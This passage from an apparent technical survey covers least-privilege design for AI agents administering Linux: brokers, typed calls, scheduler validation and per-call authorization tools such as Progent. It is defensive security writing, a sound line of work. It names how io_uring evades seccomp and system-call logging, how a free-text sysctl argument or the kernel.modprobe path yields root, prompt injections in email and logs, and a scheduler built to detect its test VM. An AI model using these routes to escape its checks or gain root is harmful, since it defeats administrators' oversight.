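The assumption of uniform bug density is also doubtful. Yiwen Li, another commenter, reported that his research group had traced the kernel line by line and found fewer bugs in heavily used code than in rarely used code. If so, a normal workload runs mostly through the safer parts of the kernel, and the measurement understates what an attacker gains by reaching the rarely used code.

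*A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) repeated the measurement on more systems. Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines and is known for its minimal design, used the most host kernel functions. But this count doesn't measure how many barriers an attacker must cross before reaching those functions. Kata also had a high count, although an attacker inside a Kata container must get past both a virtual machine and the usual container restrictions.

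Some readers of Edge's article complained that IBM had invented the metric to promote Nabla. Bottomley had already said in the talk that he wanted to be able to claim that Nabla was more secure than virtual machines. He also called the measure crude. He suspected that the design of an interface matters more than the lines of code behind it, because attackers have exploited some system calls repeatedly and others never.

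### Weighting system calls by past exploits

In *SecQuant*, Jang, Song and colleagues (2022) scored the risk of individual system calls. They collected 298 published programs that exploit flaws in the Linux kernel and identified the system calls each one uses. Simply counting the calls would have been misleading, because the most common were routine ones such as `close`, which closes a file, and `exit`, which ends a program. They therefore adapted a method from text search that gives more weight to words that appear in few documents than to words that appear in most.

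They group the exploits by the flaw they attack. For a system call s and an exploit e that uses it, the value is:

V(s, e) = (severity ÷ 10) × (exploits in e's group that use s ÷ (size of the group + 1)) × log₂₉₈(298 ÷ (all exploits that use s + 1))

Severity is the flaw's public score out of 10. The middle factor is high when most exploits for a flaw use the call, which suggests that the attack needs it. The logarithm is high when few exploits overall use the call. The call's risk weight is the average of V over all the exploits that use it.

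The top-ranked of the 185 calls was `capset`, which changes a process's capabilities. It was involved in only one flaw, which had a severity of 10. If a single exploit represents that flaw, the weight is 1 × 1/2 × 0.88 = 0.44, which matches the published value. `capset` therefore appears to rank first because of one exploit for a flaw from 2000. `io_uring_register`, part of a fast input/output facility, tied for fourth place with `getresuid`, which only reads a process's user IDs. The two calls have identical weights, so they may come from the same exploit, with `getresuid` playing a minor part. `close` came last, but Jang and colleagues warn against treating it as harmless because real attacks have used it.

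Next, they ran test programs inside several container systems and recorded which system calls reached the host. With runc, the program that Docker normally uses to start containers, 176 of 188 tested calls reached it. One version of gVisor let through 37 of 190, and one version of Kata let through 43 of 191. The container systems also make host calls of their own. When a test program opened one file inside gVisor, the host received 20 `futex` calls, 10 `ptrace` calls and more than a dozen others.

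The final score gives full weight to calls that pass straight through and less to calls the container system generates, because an attacker has less control over those. Jang and colleagues conclude that gVisor and Kata expose the host 4.2 to 7.5 times less than ordinary container systems do. The apparent conflict with Bottomley's result for gVisor arises because the two methods measure different things. gVisor causes a lot of host kernel code to run, but the program inside it can choose relatively little of what runs, which matters more when the agent is untrusted.

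The scores also changed as developers updated the software. Over about three years, the number of tested calls that gVisor passed through rose from 33 to 37, and the added calls had higher risk weights than those removed. An update can therefore make an inventory outdated even if nobody has changed the agent's permissions.

### io_uring and the limits of watching system calls

A score based on past exploits is of little use for a new kernel feature, because attackers have not had time to exploit it. Linux added io_uring in 2019 to speed up input and output. Ordinarily, a program makes a separate system call each time it reads a file or sends data. With io_uring, it writes its requests to a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel. These requests can open files and make network connections, as well as read and write data.

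The program can then call `io_uring_enter` once to have the kernel process a batch of requests. In an optional mode described in *The io_uring Promotion in kernelCTF And Two Vulnerabilities Analysis*, a kernel thread checks the queue regularly and processes any requests it finds, so the program doesn't need a system call for each one. io_uring adds only three entries to an inventory of system calls.

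Requests queued through io_uring bypass many filters and logs, which monitor the point where a program makes a system call. If an administrator uses seccomp to block `connect` but permits io_uring, an agent can still open a network connection by putting the request in the queue, and the kernel will carry it out without a `connect` call. A log of system calls will show that the agent set up a queue, but not which addresses it contacted or which files it opened through it. The administrator can block `io_uring_setup`, which creates the queue, or place the check deeper in the kernel, where both queued and ordinary requests pass.

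The code behind those three calls, io_uring, has also had many serious flaws. Google pays researchers who demonstrate new ways to exploit the Linux kernel. In June 2023, it reported that 60% of the submissions in the previous year had exploited io_uring and that it had paid about $1 million for them, out of $1.8 million since the program began. Every submission that got past Google's additional defenses used an io_uring flaw. Google decided to limit io_uring to trusted components in its products. Researchers looking for a reward tend to pick the easiest target, as an attacker probably would, so the 60% doesn't measure io_uring's share of the kernel's exploitable flaws.

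Google's program later excluded io_uring, then allowed it again from December 13, 2024 to February 26, 2025 to see whether it had become more secure. The organizers would have accepted five submissions and received three. *The io_uring Promotion in kernelCTF And Two Vulnerabilities Analysis* takes this as a sign that io_uring is now a much harder target. That may be true, but the trial was short, and three successful attacks in 75 days are still a good reason to block io_uring for any agent that doesn't need it.

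### When one of the tools is a shell

An agent's access depends more on what its tools can do than on how many it has, though developers usually see access as a list of tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, distinguishes narrow tools, such as one that only transfers a particular cryptocurrency, from general-purpose tools, which can control a web browser or run any code. A general-purpose tool adds far more to what an agent can do. An agent with only a shell may therefore have much more access than one with 30 narrow tools, and removing 29 of an agent's 30 tools reduces its access very little if the remaining one is a shell.

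The tools in that study use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Many MCP servers, the programs that offer these tools, run directly on the user's machine with the user's permissions and little isolation.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP servers for operations that matter to security. They found network operations in 1,438 servers (56%), system operations such as starting other programs in 1,237 (48%), file operations in 613 (24%) and low-level memory operations in 25 (1%).

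Li and colleagues call many of these operations privileged, but most don't need root. Any ordinary program can send a web request or start another program. The scan also shows only that an operation appears somewhere in the code. The agent may have no way to trigger it or choose its arguments. The 48% is therefore not the share of servers that give an agent a shell.

Some servers do come close to that. One server that Li and colleagues examined would look on a tool list like a narrow tool for publishing a blog. It publishes posts by running commands for git, a program that tracks changes to files. It didn't properly check the text it put into those commands, so an attacker could insert other commands.

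Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular servers make more aggressive use of dangerous operations. They measure popularity by stars, which users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects they like. They describe the figures in their breakdown as numbers of operations, but the totals add up to 2,562, so they are evidently numbers of servers. Read that way, the figures point in the opposite direction:

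| GitHub stars | Servers | Servers with system operations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 834 | 45% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 238 | 47% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 112 | 68% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 43 | 91% |
| Over 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

Popular projects may contain more code, which gives a scanner more chances to find such an operation. Their code may also be better written. Still, an administrator shouldn't assume that a popular server needs less access.

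### Two agents on four measures

Two hypothetical agents look after the nginx web server from the earlier example. One has a shell and can run any command as root without a password. The other runs in a sandbox that permits 20 system calls. It can use a 300-line broker, which runs as root, only to check the server's status, read recent lines from its log, and restart it.

| Measure | Shell and passwordless root | Three brokered calls |
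|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | 1 tool, or at least 300 system calls | 3 broker calls and 20 system calls |
| Reachable code | Most of the running kernel and every installed program, so millions of lines | The broker, the kernel code behind 20 system calls, and parts of systemd and nginx, here assumed to be 20,000 lines |
| Reachable effects | Any change to the machine and disclosure of any file on it | Interruptions to the website and disclosure of log lines |
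| Service rights | Those of every local service, and of every outside account whose keys are on the machine | Root, through the broker and systemd |

Counting tools makes the agent with the shell look more restricted, because it has one tool and the other agent has three. It is less restricted when measured by system calls.

The amount of reachable code is not very informative for the agent with the shell, because that agent can get root without exploiting a flaw. It matters only if there is another barrier, such as a virtual machine around the whole system. It is much more informative for the brokered agent, since a flaw in those 20,000 lines could let the agent take control of the machine through three harmless-looking calls.

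The brokered agent's effects are few enough to list, but the list has to include the effects of repeated and combined calls. One restart briefly interrupts the website, while a restart every few seconds keeps it offline. The log can contain visitors' network addresses, which the harness will send to the company that runs the model. No such list is possible for the agent with the shell, so the administrator can only list what is valuable on the machine or accessible from it, and assume that the agent can reach all of it.

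Service rights expose a weakness in the brokered design that is easy to miss in the other rows. The broker does only three things, but it has root privileges, so an attacker who takes it over gains them too. The designer could instead run it under a separate account with permission to read the log, and add a polkit rule that lets this account restart nginx and do nothing else. An attacker who took over the broker could then read the log and restart the server. These changes would hardly affect the number of calls, the amount of reachable code or the intended effects.

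If the designer replaces the status call with one that lets the agent rewrite nginx's configuration, the agent still has three calls, and the reachable code grows only by the part of nginx that handles the new settings. Comparing the two versions by calls or lines of code would therefore show almost no difference. But the agent could now misuse nginx's root privilege, as in the earlier configuration example, and the broker's limited account wouldn't prevent it. The agent wouldn't need to save a module for nginx to load, because the configuration can also name almost any system file as the server's log, and nginx would write text into that file.

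## Designing the privileged calls

Even a small call can open a path to root, so the designer has to first identify the changes and disclosures the agent's task requires, then design the narrowest call that produces them.

### From a task to a call

For an agent that keeps a website running, the work has six steps:

1. List the effects the task needs, and the effects the agent must never cause. This agent needs to find out whether nginx is running, read its recent errors and restart it. It doesn't need to change which files nginx serves.
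2. Separate deciding from executing. The model decides that a restart would help, and a broker carries it out. The model never handles a password or a root process.
3. Choose the form of the interface, which can be anything from a full shell to a single call without arguments.
4. Constrain the arguments. Each value the agent supplies should come from a fixed list or range, and the broker should fill in everything else.
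5. Check preconditions at the moment of the call. If nginx's configuration file contains an error, nginx will stop and fail to start again, so the broker should test the file before it restarts the server.
6. Provide a way back. A restart has none, because the visitors it cut off have already lost their connections, so the broker should limit how often the agent can restart the server.

If designers begin with the third step because a suitable tool already exists and is easy to connect, the agent gets every effect the tool can have, whether or not the task needs it.

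### Four forms of interface

Most privileged interfaces for agents take one of four forms, or combine several.

| Form | What the agent sends | What has to work for the limits to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Root shell | Any command | The model's own judgment |
| Permitted commands | A command line | A check that reads the command exactly as the shell does |
| Typed calls | The name of an operation and a few values | The broker's checks and the designer's list of effects |
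| Submitted artifact | A program or configuration file | The validator, the test environment and the program that installs the file |

A root shell needs no design work and lets an agent deal with faults that nobody foresaw, but nothing except the model limits the damage. In *TuxBot* (Liargkovas, Franke et al., 2026), an agent with a terminal was tuning a machine that was running a database test. With no attacker involved, it began switching off processor cores, changing how much unwritten data the machine could hold in memory, and replacing whole tuning profiles. A root shell is reasonable on a machine that holds nothing valuable, can't reach anything valuable and can be rebuilt in minutes.

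A list of permitted commands is quick to write and easy for most administrators to read, but the program that checks a command's text may interpret it differently from the shell that runs it. *ParseGap* (2026) found that all eight coding agents it examined pass approved command text to a system shell. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traces three flaws in the framework's command check, all since patched, to the assumption that a command's text shows what it will do. Many ordinary programs can also start other programs, so a harmless-looking entry on the list may amount to a shell. A broker avoids much of this trouble if it starts each program directly, without a shell and with fixed arguments, which makes the list nearly a set of typed calls.

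With typed calls, the agent can send only values of a declared kind, such as a whole number from 1 to 100 or one of three service names. The broker can check every value, and a reviewer can work out what each call may do. But someone has to write and maintain every call, and a task fails if it needs something the calls don't allow. A combination of values can also be harmful even when each value is valid.

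A submitted artifact suits tasks that need new behavior, such as a new scheduling policy. The agent writes a file, a validator examines it, and the broker installs the file only if it passes. The agent never needs the right to install anything, and reviewers can take as long as they like to check the finished file. However, a program is much harder to check than a number, and it keeps running after the check, possibly in conditions that no test covered. The validator also adds code to the trusted computing base.

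### SchedCP and the full-permission baseline

SchedCP combines typed calls with submitted artifacts. It concerns the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs on which processor core and for how long. Since version 6.12, Linux has let administrators load a replacement scheduler written in eBPF through a facility called sched_ext. The Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class* describes how each core runs tasks from its own queue and checks a shared queue when its own is empty. If the shared queue is also empty, the kernel calls the loaded scheduler for more work. If the scheduler never releases a particular task, that task is left waiting, which is called starvation.

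Before building SchedCP, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (*Towards Agentic OS*, 2025) tried the root-shell approach, giving the coding agent Claude Code a shell and all permissions. They told it to write a simple first-in, first-out scheduler from an empty folder. One of three attempts succeeded, taking 33 minutes, 221 model calls and $6, while an expert typically needs about five minutes. Another attempt produced only pseudo-code, and the third produced a program that traces scheduling instead of a scheduler.

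On some workloads, the successful scheduler performed worse than Linux's default one. The agent also needed root access, could have crashed the machine during testing and had no fallback if its scheduler failed. It succeeded in one of three attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The experiment is therefore better evidence of this approach's hazards than of how often it works.

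### Three services and a chain of checks

In SchedCP, the model chooses the goal and strategy, and ordinary code handles observation and execution. SchedCP provides three services through the Model Context Protocol.

The Workload Analysis Engine reports to the agent how a program uses the processor and memory and, after a change, how speed and delay have shifted. An agent that needs more detail can read files, build applications and run profiling tools in a sandbox, or attach eBPF probes that record kernel activity.

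The Scheduler Policy Repository stores working schedulers with descriptions and past results. The agent can search it for an existing scheduler before writing a new one, which saves money and reduces the amount of untested code that reaches the kernel.

The Execution Verifier examines new schedulers in stages. The kernel's eBPF verifier checks that the program uses memory safely and ends, but not that it schedules fairly. A scheduler-specific analysis then looks for flaws such as starvation. Finally, SchedCP runs the program in a micro-VM, a small virtual machine that can crash without affecting the host. A scheduler that passes receives a signed deployment token. SchedCP then deploys the scheduler gradually, monitors performance and reverts if performance drops.

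The token lets the agent work without root. The agent presents it as evidence that a scheduler has passed validation, and a privileged component loads the scheduler. The signature must cover the exact compiled program, because otherwise an agent could validate one scheduler and deploy another. The token should also name the kernel version and expire, since a kernel update can change how the same program behaves.

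Of the three services, the analysis engine may expose the most. It installs nothing, but a kernel probe can observe programs unrelated to the agent's task, and building an application runs code from the application's source files. Observation often requires root as well. For example, *scxtop 1.1.3*, a sched_ext monitoring tool with a mode for AI-assisted analysis, has to run as root, according to its docs.rs page. A designer should therefore restrict what a read-only call can return as carefully as what other calls can change.

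### What SchedCP achieved and what remains untested

Zheng and colleagues compared SchedCP with Linux's default scheduler on several workloads. They ran each case three times and averaged the results. The table uses p99 latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish.

| Workload | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the Linux kernel | Chose and configured existing schedulers | 1.63 times as fast at first, 1.79 times after refinement |
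| schbench, a scheduler benchmark | Chose and configured existing schedulers | Worse at first; after three refinements, p99 latency 2.11 times better and throughput 1.60 times higher |
| Eight batch workloads, such as video conversion | Wrote a new scheduler that runs the longest job first | 20% lower average latency |

The largest gains came from existing schedulers, so most of the benefit didn't require the agent to submit code. The project's web page, eunomia-bpf's *SchedCP*, lists seven tools, of which only `create_and_verify_scheduler` accepts new source code. An administrator could leave that tool out and still let the agent choose among reviewed schedulers. The tool that starts a scheduler accepts custom configurations, and these would need fixed options and ranges too.

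SchedCP cut the time to generate a scheduler from 33 to 2.5 minutes and the cost from $6 to $0.45, both by a factor of about 13. The comparison is loose because the $6 comes from a single successful run on a different task. That run also started from an empty folder, while SchedCP's agent had a library of schedulers.

The safety claims have less support than the performance claims. Zheng and colleagues designed the interface for an agent that may be careless. They don't report any attempt to attack it or how many faulty schedulers each stage of validation caught. A scheduler could behave well in a small virtual machine and badly on their 86-core test machine, either by accident or because the agent wrote it to detect the difference.

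The system has about 10,000 lines of code, including tests. By Heiser's rule of thumb, that would mean 10 to 30 bugs, though bugs in the tests matter less. This is a lot of trusted code compared with a 300-line broker, and the count doesn't include the virtual machine software or the eBPF verifier.

The setup instructions also weaken the separation that the paper describes, because they require users to put their `sudo` password in an environment variable before starting the tool. On Linux, a program normally passes its environment variables to the programs it starts. Unless the tool removes the password first, an agent it launches could read the password and run any command that the user can run as root. eunomia-bpf describes the project as experimental, and anyone who plans to rely on it should first confirm in the released code that each validation stage exists and runs.

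### Later agents that write kernel code

*MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) takes the submitted-artifact form further by generating a complete scheduler for each combination of machine, main program and background job. The model works within a fixed project layout and can write only four files. Across 120 combinations, the generated schedulers improved the main program's performance by an average of 26.5% over Linux's default scheduler.

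MorphSched's acceptance test deals with a problem that affects any agent working toward a measured goal. A scheduler can speed up a database by starving everything else on the machine. For programs where delay matters most, MorphSched therefore accepts a scheduler only if it meets two conditions:

L ≤ α · L₀ and B ≥ ρ · B₀

Here L is the main program's p99 latency, B is the amount of background work completed, and L₀ and B₀ are the same measurements under the default scheduler. α sets the required improvement in latency, and ρ sets the share of background work that must still be completed. In one Redis test, p99 latency fell from 14.087 to 10.879 milliseconds, while the background job kept 89.2% of its speed. That result passes if ρ is 0.85, the value in a plan that MorphSched generated for this kind of case, but would fail if ρ were 0.90.

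These measurements rejected more candidates than the compiler and the eBPF verifier did. In a sample of 24 cases, MorphSched produced 69 candidate schedulers. Twelve failed to compile or pass verification, and 33 more passed both checks but missed their performance targets. The generated schedulers stayed stable during the benchmark runs, but Zhang and colleagues caution that their checks do not prove correctness and that production use would need longer stress tests and stronger analysis.

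The four files also include one that the eBPF verifier never examines. A sched_ext scheduler has a part that runs in the kernel and an ordinary program that loads it, and in MorphSched the model writes the main file of both. The loading program needs privilege. If it runs as root, the agent has in effect submitted a root program, which a check of only the kernel part misses. A safer broker would use its own fixed loader and accept only the kernel part from the agent.

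Designers can also restrict the language the agent writes in. In *KernelScript*, Wang, Sun and Zheng (2026) describe a language for eBPF applications whose compiler checks that the kernel part and the ordinary program agree on the data they share. It rejected all 31 faulty programs in their test set, though they had written 28 of them themselves. The other three came from earlier research, and they confirmed that the standard C tools still built and loaded the faulty code. One of these programs wrote a 16-byte value into an 8-byte slot, and the extra bytes were lost without an error. Such a language catches mistakes before they reach the kernel, as long as the broker compiles the source itself instead of accepting a compiled file from the agent.

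Some agents submit code for which no equivalent of the eBPF verifier exists. *LLM-Driven Kernel Evolution* (2025) presents AutoDriver, which uses a model to adapt Linux device drivers when the kernel changes. A person should review each patch before anyone loads it, because a driver has the kernel's full privilege.

### A broker for three kernel parameters

Many tuning tasks don't need new code, because Linux already has more than 1,200 adjustable parameters. TuxBot shows how an agent can change some of them through typed calls. A model proposes new values for up to 41 parameters, and a validator checks each proposal before it reaches the kernel. The program applies changes under a lock so two updates can't overlap. It keeps the old configuration if a write fails, and restores the original settings when the session ends.

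A smaller broker might let an agent tune a web server with three parameters. The first two set the lowest and highest processor speed, as percentages of the maximum. The third sets how long the kernel keeps checking for network data before it lets a waiting program sleep.

| Argument | Kernel parameter | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| `min_speed` | `min_perf_pct` | Whole numbers from 20 to 70 (percent) |
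| `max_speed` | `max_perf_pct` | Whole numbers from 50 to 100 (percent) |
| `poll_time` | `net.core.busy_poll` | Whole numbers from 0 to 100 (microseconds) |

The agent sends a request like this:

```
set_tuning(min_speed=40, max_speed=90, poll_time=50,
           based_on=17, trial_seconds=300)
```

The number 17 identifies the configuration that the agent last read. `trial_seconds` may be any whole number from 30 to 300. The broker then works through these steps:

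1. It gets the caller's account from the kernel, not from the request, and confirms that this account may use the call.
2. It rejects unknown arguments, missing values and anything other than a whole number within the permitted range.
3. It takes a lock and confirms that configuration 17 is still in force and that no other trial is running. If someone has changed the settings since the agent read them, the agent's reasoning may no longer apply.
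4. It confirms that the minimum speed doesn't exceed the maximum.
5. It saves the current values and the trial's deadline in a file that only root can change.
6. It writes the new values, reads them back and restores the old ones if any value differs from the request.

The last step is necessary because the kernel may adjust a value without reporting an error. The order of writing also matters. If the current minimum and maximum speeds are 20 and 50 and the new ones are 60 and 90, the broker has to raise the maximum first. Otherwise the minimum would briefly exceed the maximum, and the kernel might reject or alter the value.

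Suppose that the agent requests a minimum of 70 and a maximum of 60. Both values are within their ranges, but they contradict each other. The broker replies:

```
refused: min_speed (70) must not exceed max_speed (60)
changed: nothing
current: min_speed=20, max_speed=100, poll_time=0, configuration 17
```

Explaining a refusal helps the agent correct its request instead of looking for another route. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules on agents from within the kernel and explains its refusals. It reports 2.0 to 3.2 times as many correct outcomes as four alternatives. The most relevant alternative also enforced rules in the kernel but gave no explanation. An agent deliberately probing the broker learns from explanations too, but it learns little if the rules are already public, as open design recommends. A refusal should still not reveal anything that the caller couldn't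 read directly.

If the broker accepts the original request, the trial begins. Say that the server's p99 latency was 12 milliseconds and the broker's limit is 1.5 times that, or 18 milliseconds. If latency rises to 31 milliseconds, the broker restores the saved values and records both changes:

```
18: min_speed=40, max_speed=90,  poll_time=50  trial started
19: min_speed=20, max_speed=100, poll_time=0   restored, p99 31 ms (limit 18 ms)
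```

The broker should take this measurement from a source that the agent can't alter. It should restore the old values if the trial ends without a request to keep the new ones, since the agent may have crashed or lost its connection. If the broker crashes, it can find the unfinished trial in the saved file when it restarts.

### Valid values can still do damage

The TuxBot experiments illustrate why the ranges in this example are much tighter than the kernel's own limits. Liargkovas and colleagues compared TuxBot with MLOS, a tuning program that searches for good values without information about what the parameters mean. In one run with Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory, MLOS repeatedly chose harmful settings. It set the polling time to 975, and later set the minimum processor speed to 70% and the maximum to 10%. The worst settings raised p99 latency from about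 1.4 to 68 milliseconds. The broker above would refuse all of these settings, although good ranges are easier to choose after seeing such a run.

In the main experiments, every tuning program changed parameters through the same typed interface. While MLOS was tuning Xapian, a search engine, it raised Xapian's p99 latency from about 53 milliseconds to an average of 25 seconds. The typed calls kept MLOS from switching off processor cores, but it could still make a service unusable by changing the parameters it was allowed to change.

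Restoring the old values doesn't always repair such damage. While the settings are bad, requests can pile up faster than the server handles them, and the backlog can keep the server slow after the settings return to normal. The broker can't recover requests that failed while the settings were bad, but it can reduce the risk of a lasting slowdown by allowing only narrow ranges, keeping trials short, and sending some traffic to another server when it restores the settings.

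### How one free-text argument undoes the design

A test program can check this broker's range and consistency rules exhaustively. The ranges allow 51 × 51 × 101 = 262,701 combinations of values, and the rule about minimum and maximum speed excludes 21,210 of them, which leaves 241,491. The program could try every combination within seconds, which comes close to the complete analysis that Anderson wanted.

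Suppose a developer adds an optional text argument called `extra`, for parameters that the team forgot. The broker passes this text to `sysctl`, the standard command for changing kernel parameters. The change adds perhaps two lines to the broker, the interface still has one call, and the checks on the other arguments still pass. But `sysctl` can change `kernel.modprobe`, which holds the path of a program that the kernel runs as root when it needs a module. An agent that can change this path and save a file of its own can take over the machine. If the broker also builds the `sysctl` command through a shell, the agent may be able to take over without changing that parameter, by putting shell commands in `extra`.

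Free text can enter an interface in less obvious ways. TuxBot's structured replies have a field for optional commands alongside the parameter values, and a reviewer should check what the host does with those commands. Even a `reason` argument that the broker only logs should have a length limit, because a model may later read the log and treat the text as an instruction.

Text is less dangerous when the program that interprets it has no more authority than the sender. *An Agentic OS Kernel for Flexible and Enhanced Semantics* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes IntentOS, a version of Linux with a system call that accepts requests in ordinary language. A language model turns each request into a sequence of small kernel operations, each of which checks its arguments and the caller's rights, much as an ordinary system call does. If those checks are sound, a misleading request can produce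 a bad plan but can't give the caller new rights. The `extra` argument has no such protection, because a root program acts on it for an agent that lacks root. However, IntentOS splits system calls into smaller operations that a plan can combine freely, so its checks have to hold for far more sequences than Linux's developers considered.

### When the calls are too narrow

Narrow calls also prevent useful work. If the web server is slow because its disk is full, an agent that can only adjust three tuning parameters can't fix it and may waste hours changing processor speeds. An agent that can only restart nginx may keep restarting a server whose problem is an expired certificate.

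TuxBot's results suggest how much a narrow interface limits tuning. On three database workloads, tuning one or two parameters left performance close to the default. Tuning eight cut p99 latency to about a third of its default value, and tuning 16, 32 or 41 did no better. The three-parameter broker would therefore probably miss much of the possible gain, but a broker for 41 parameters would add risk without an obvious benefit. The best number will differ for other workloads and will become harder to choose as more of the kernel becomes adjustable. *Xkernel* (2025), for example, presents a way to change performance-related constants that were previously fixed in the kernel's code while the kernel is running.

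When a call is missing, developers usually add a general one, such as `run_command`, for emergencies. It solves the immediate problem and every similar one, so the agent and its developers soon rely on it. The checks on the other calls then protect against very little. Developers under pressure may also grant broad access less visibly, by giving the agent an administrator's password for an afternoon.

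A broker can make this less tempting by giving the agent a legitimate way to report that it is stuck. One option is a call that sends a proposed command and an explanation to an administrator, who decides whether to run it. This is slow, but it lets the work continue without giving the agent a shell. The administrator has to read the command and not rely on the explanation, which may be mistaken or come from an injected instruction.

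The designer can also use the proposals and the broker's refusals to find out what the interface lacks. If the agent asks to free disk space every week, the designer can add a call that deletes compressed logs older than 30 days from one directory and takes no file name from the agent. A request that comes up once a year probably doesn't justify a permanent call, and an administrator can handle it by hand. For open-ended diagnosis, the designer can give the agent a root shell on a disposable copy of the server, without customer data, working passwords or a connection to the real system. Any fix the agent finds there still has to go through the broker or an administrator.

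## Granting privileges for a task and withdrawing them

A broker with well-designed calls still has to decide which calls an agent may use for the current task, and for how long. An agent diagnosing a slow website doesn't need the restart call until it finds a reason to restart something, and it doesn't need the call after the job is done. Least privilege therefore means limiting when an agent holds each right as well as which rights it holds.

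### Why an agent's needs are hard to predict

Each task is new and often loosely worded, so the privileges an agent needs are harder to list in advance than those of an ordinary app. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set the user's request requires. They concede that only an oracle could define this set and that defenders often don't know it in advance.

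*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a task in which the privileges an agent needs emerge during the work. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent only needs to find that email. The list includes posting a summary of the user's recent emails to Slack, so the agent now needs to read other emails and send a Slack message. One of those emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker, which requires permission to send email.

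Alice's list and the attacker's instruction both reach the agent as email text, and acting on either requires rights the agent didn't have at the start. The system can't finish the job if it refuses every request for new rights, but granting them all lets the attacker take the inbox.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) raises the problem that a task may not have a single smallest set of rights. For example, an agent might be able to find out why nginx failed by reading either nginx's log directory or the system journal. Each source contains information that the other lacks, so the better choice depends on which disclosure the administrator minds less.

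Users often avoid these difficulties by granting too much. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one GitHub repository. A classic access token with the broad `repo` scope would give it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. Models don't reliably choose the less privileged tool themselves. The paper also cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool than necessary over 30% of the time.

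### Where a grant can be narrowed

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should authorize each tool call separately instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. A designer can narrow an agent's rights at five levels: the tools the model can see, the tools it may call now, the arguments it may use, the amount of data a call returns, and the rights a sub-agent inherits.

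Developers easily confuse the first two levels. Hiding a tool from the model makes a call to it less likely, but the model can still output the tool's name, and the call will work unless the harness refuses it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits three common agent frameworks, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and finds that they treat showing a tool as permission to use it. By default, all three control which tools the model gets but do not check whether each call is authorized with its actual arguments.

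Limits on arguments can let an agent restart nginx but no other service, and limits on returned data can let it read 50 log lines instead of the whole log. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are add-on packages for agents, and confirmed excess privilege in 6,590, or about 10%. Most of these skills combined access to data with actions that the user had not intended.

A main agent often passes part of a task to a sub-agent, which needs its own limits. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, which controls a coding agent that can read and change files and run shell commands. Before the agent has seen any text from the code repository, CapScope sets a ceiling on privileges for the whole task, based on a prediction of what the task needs. Instructions hidden in the repository therefore cannot influence the prediction. When the main agent delegates work, it requests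 a grant of privileges for the sub-agent, and this grant cannot exceed the ceiling.

Agents whose permissions are limited separately can still be unsafe in combination. Parisel (2026) points out in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that an agent without access to sensitive data may have the authority to approve another agent's access. Similarly, a diagnostic agent that can't restart anything might write a report that leads a repair agent to restart the wrong service. The repair agent is then a confused deputy, and reviewing each agent's permissions separately would probably miss the problem.

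### Progent: rules for every tool call

Progent checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can restrict the arguments, for example by allowing Slack messages only to Alice. Rules that forbid a call take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Ordinary code makes these decisions, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

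A language model drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change. It makes this decision without seeing the call's result, which could contain an injected instruction. If an update seems necessary, the model then reads the result and proposes a new policy.

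Progent compares the new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. An update that fails this check needs approval. In the email example, limiting Slack messages to Alice takes effect automatically, but adding the right to send email requires approval, even if the attacker's text has manipulated the model that writes the policy.

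Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel and office tools and hides injected instructions in the data they return. OpenAI's GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy writer. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defense and 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, another benchmark with simulated tools, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Shi and colleagues don't report how much time the extra model calls added.

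The 1.0% figure comes from a setting that automatically approved every proposed expansion, so the solver's comparison blocked nothing. The result mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote rules and resisted injected text. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

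Progent doesn't stop attacks that use only the calls a task needs. It also suits typed calls better than a shell, because a rule that matches patterns in shell commands has the same weakness as a list of permitted commands. Progent's proxy mode protects an existing agent without changes to its code, but it doesn't cover tools built into the agent, and a coding agent's shell is often built in.

### MiniScope: the smallest set of existing permissions

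*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses permissions that online services already define instead of having a model write rules. Many services use OAuth, a protocol that lets a user give another program limited access without sharing a password. OAuth divides access into scopes, such as one for reading email and a broader one for managing it. MiniScope treats a scope that supports more tools as broader and therefore more sensitive.

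The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope looks for the least sensitive set of scopes that covers it. In its simplest form, this is an optimization problem:

minimize Σ wₛxₛ, so that at least one granted scope covers each planned call
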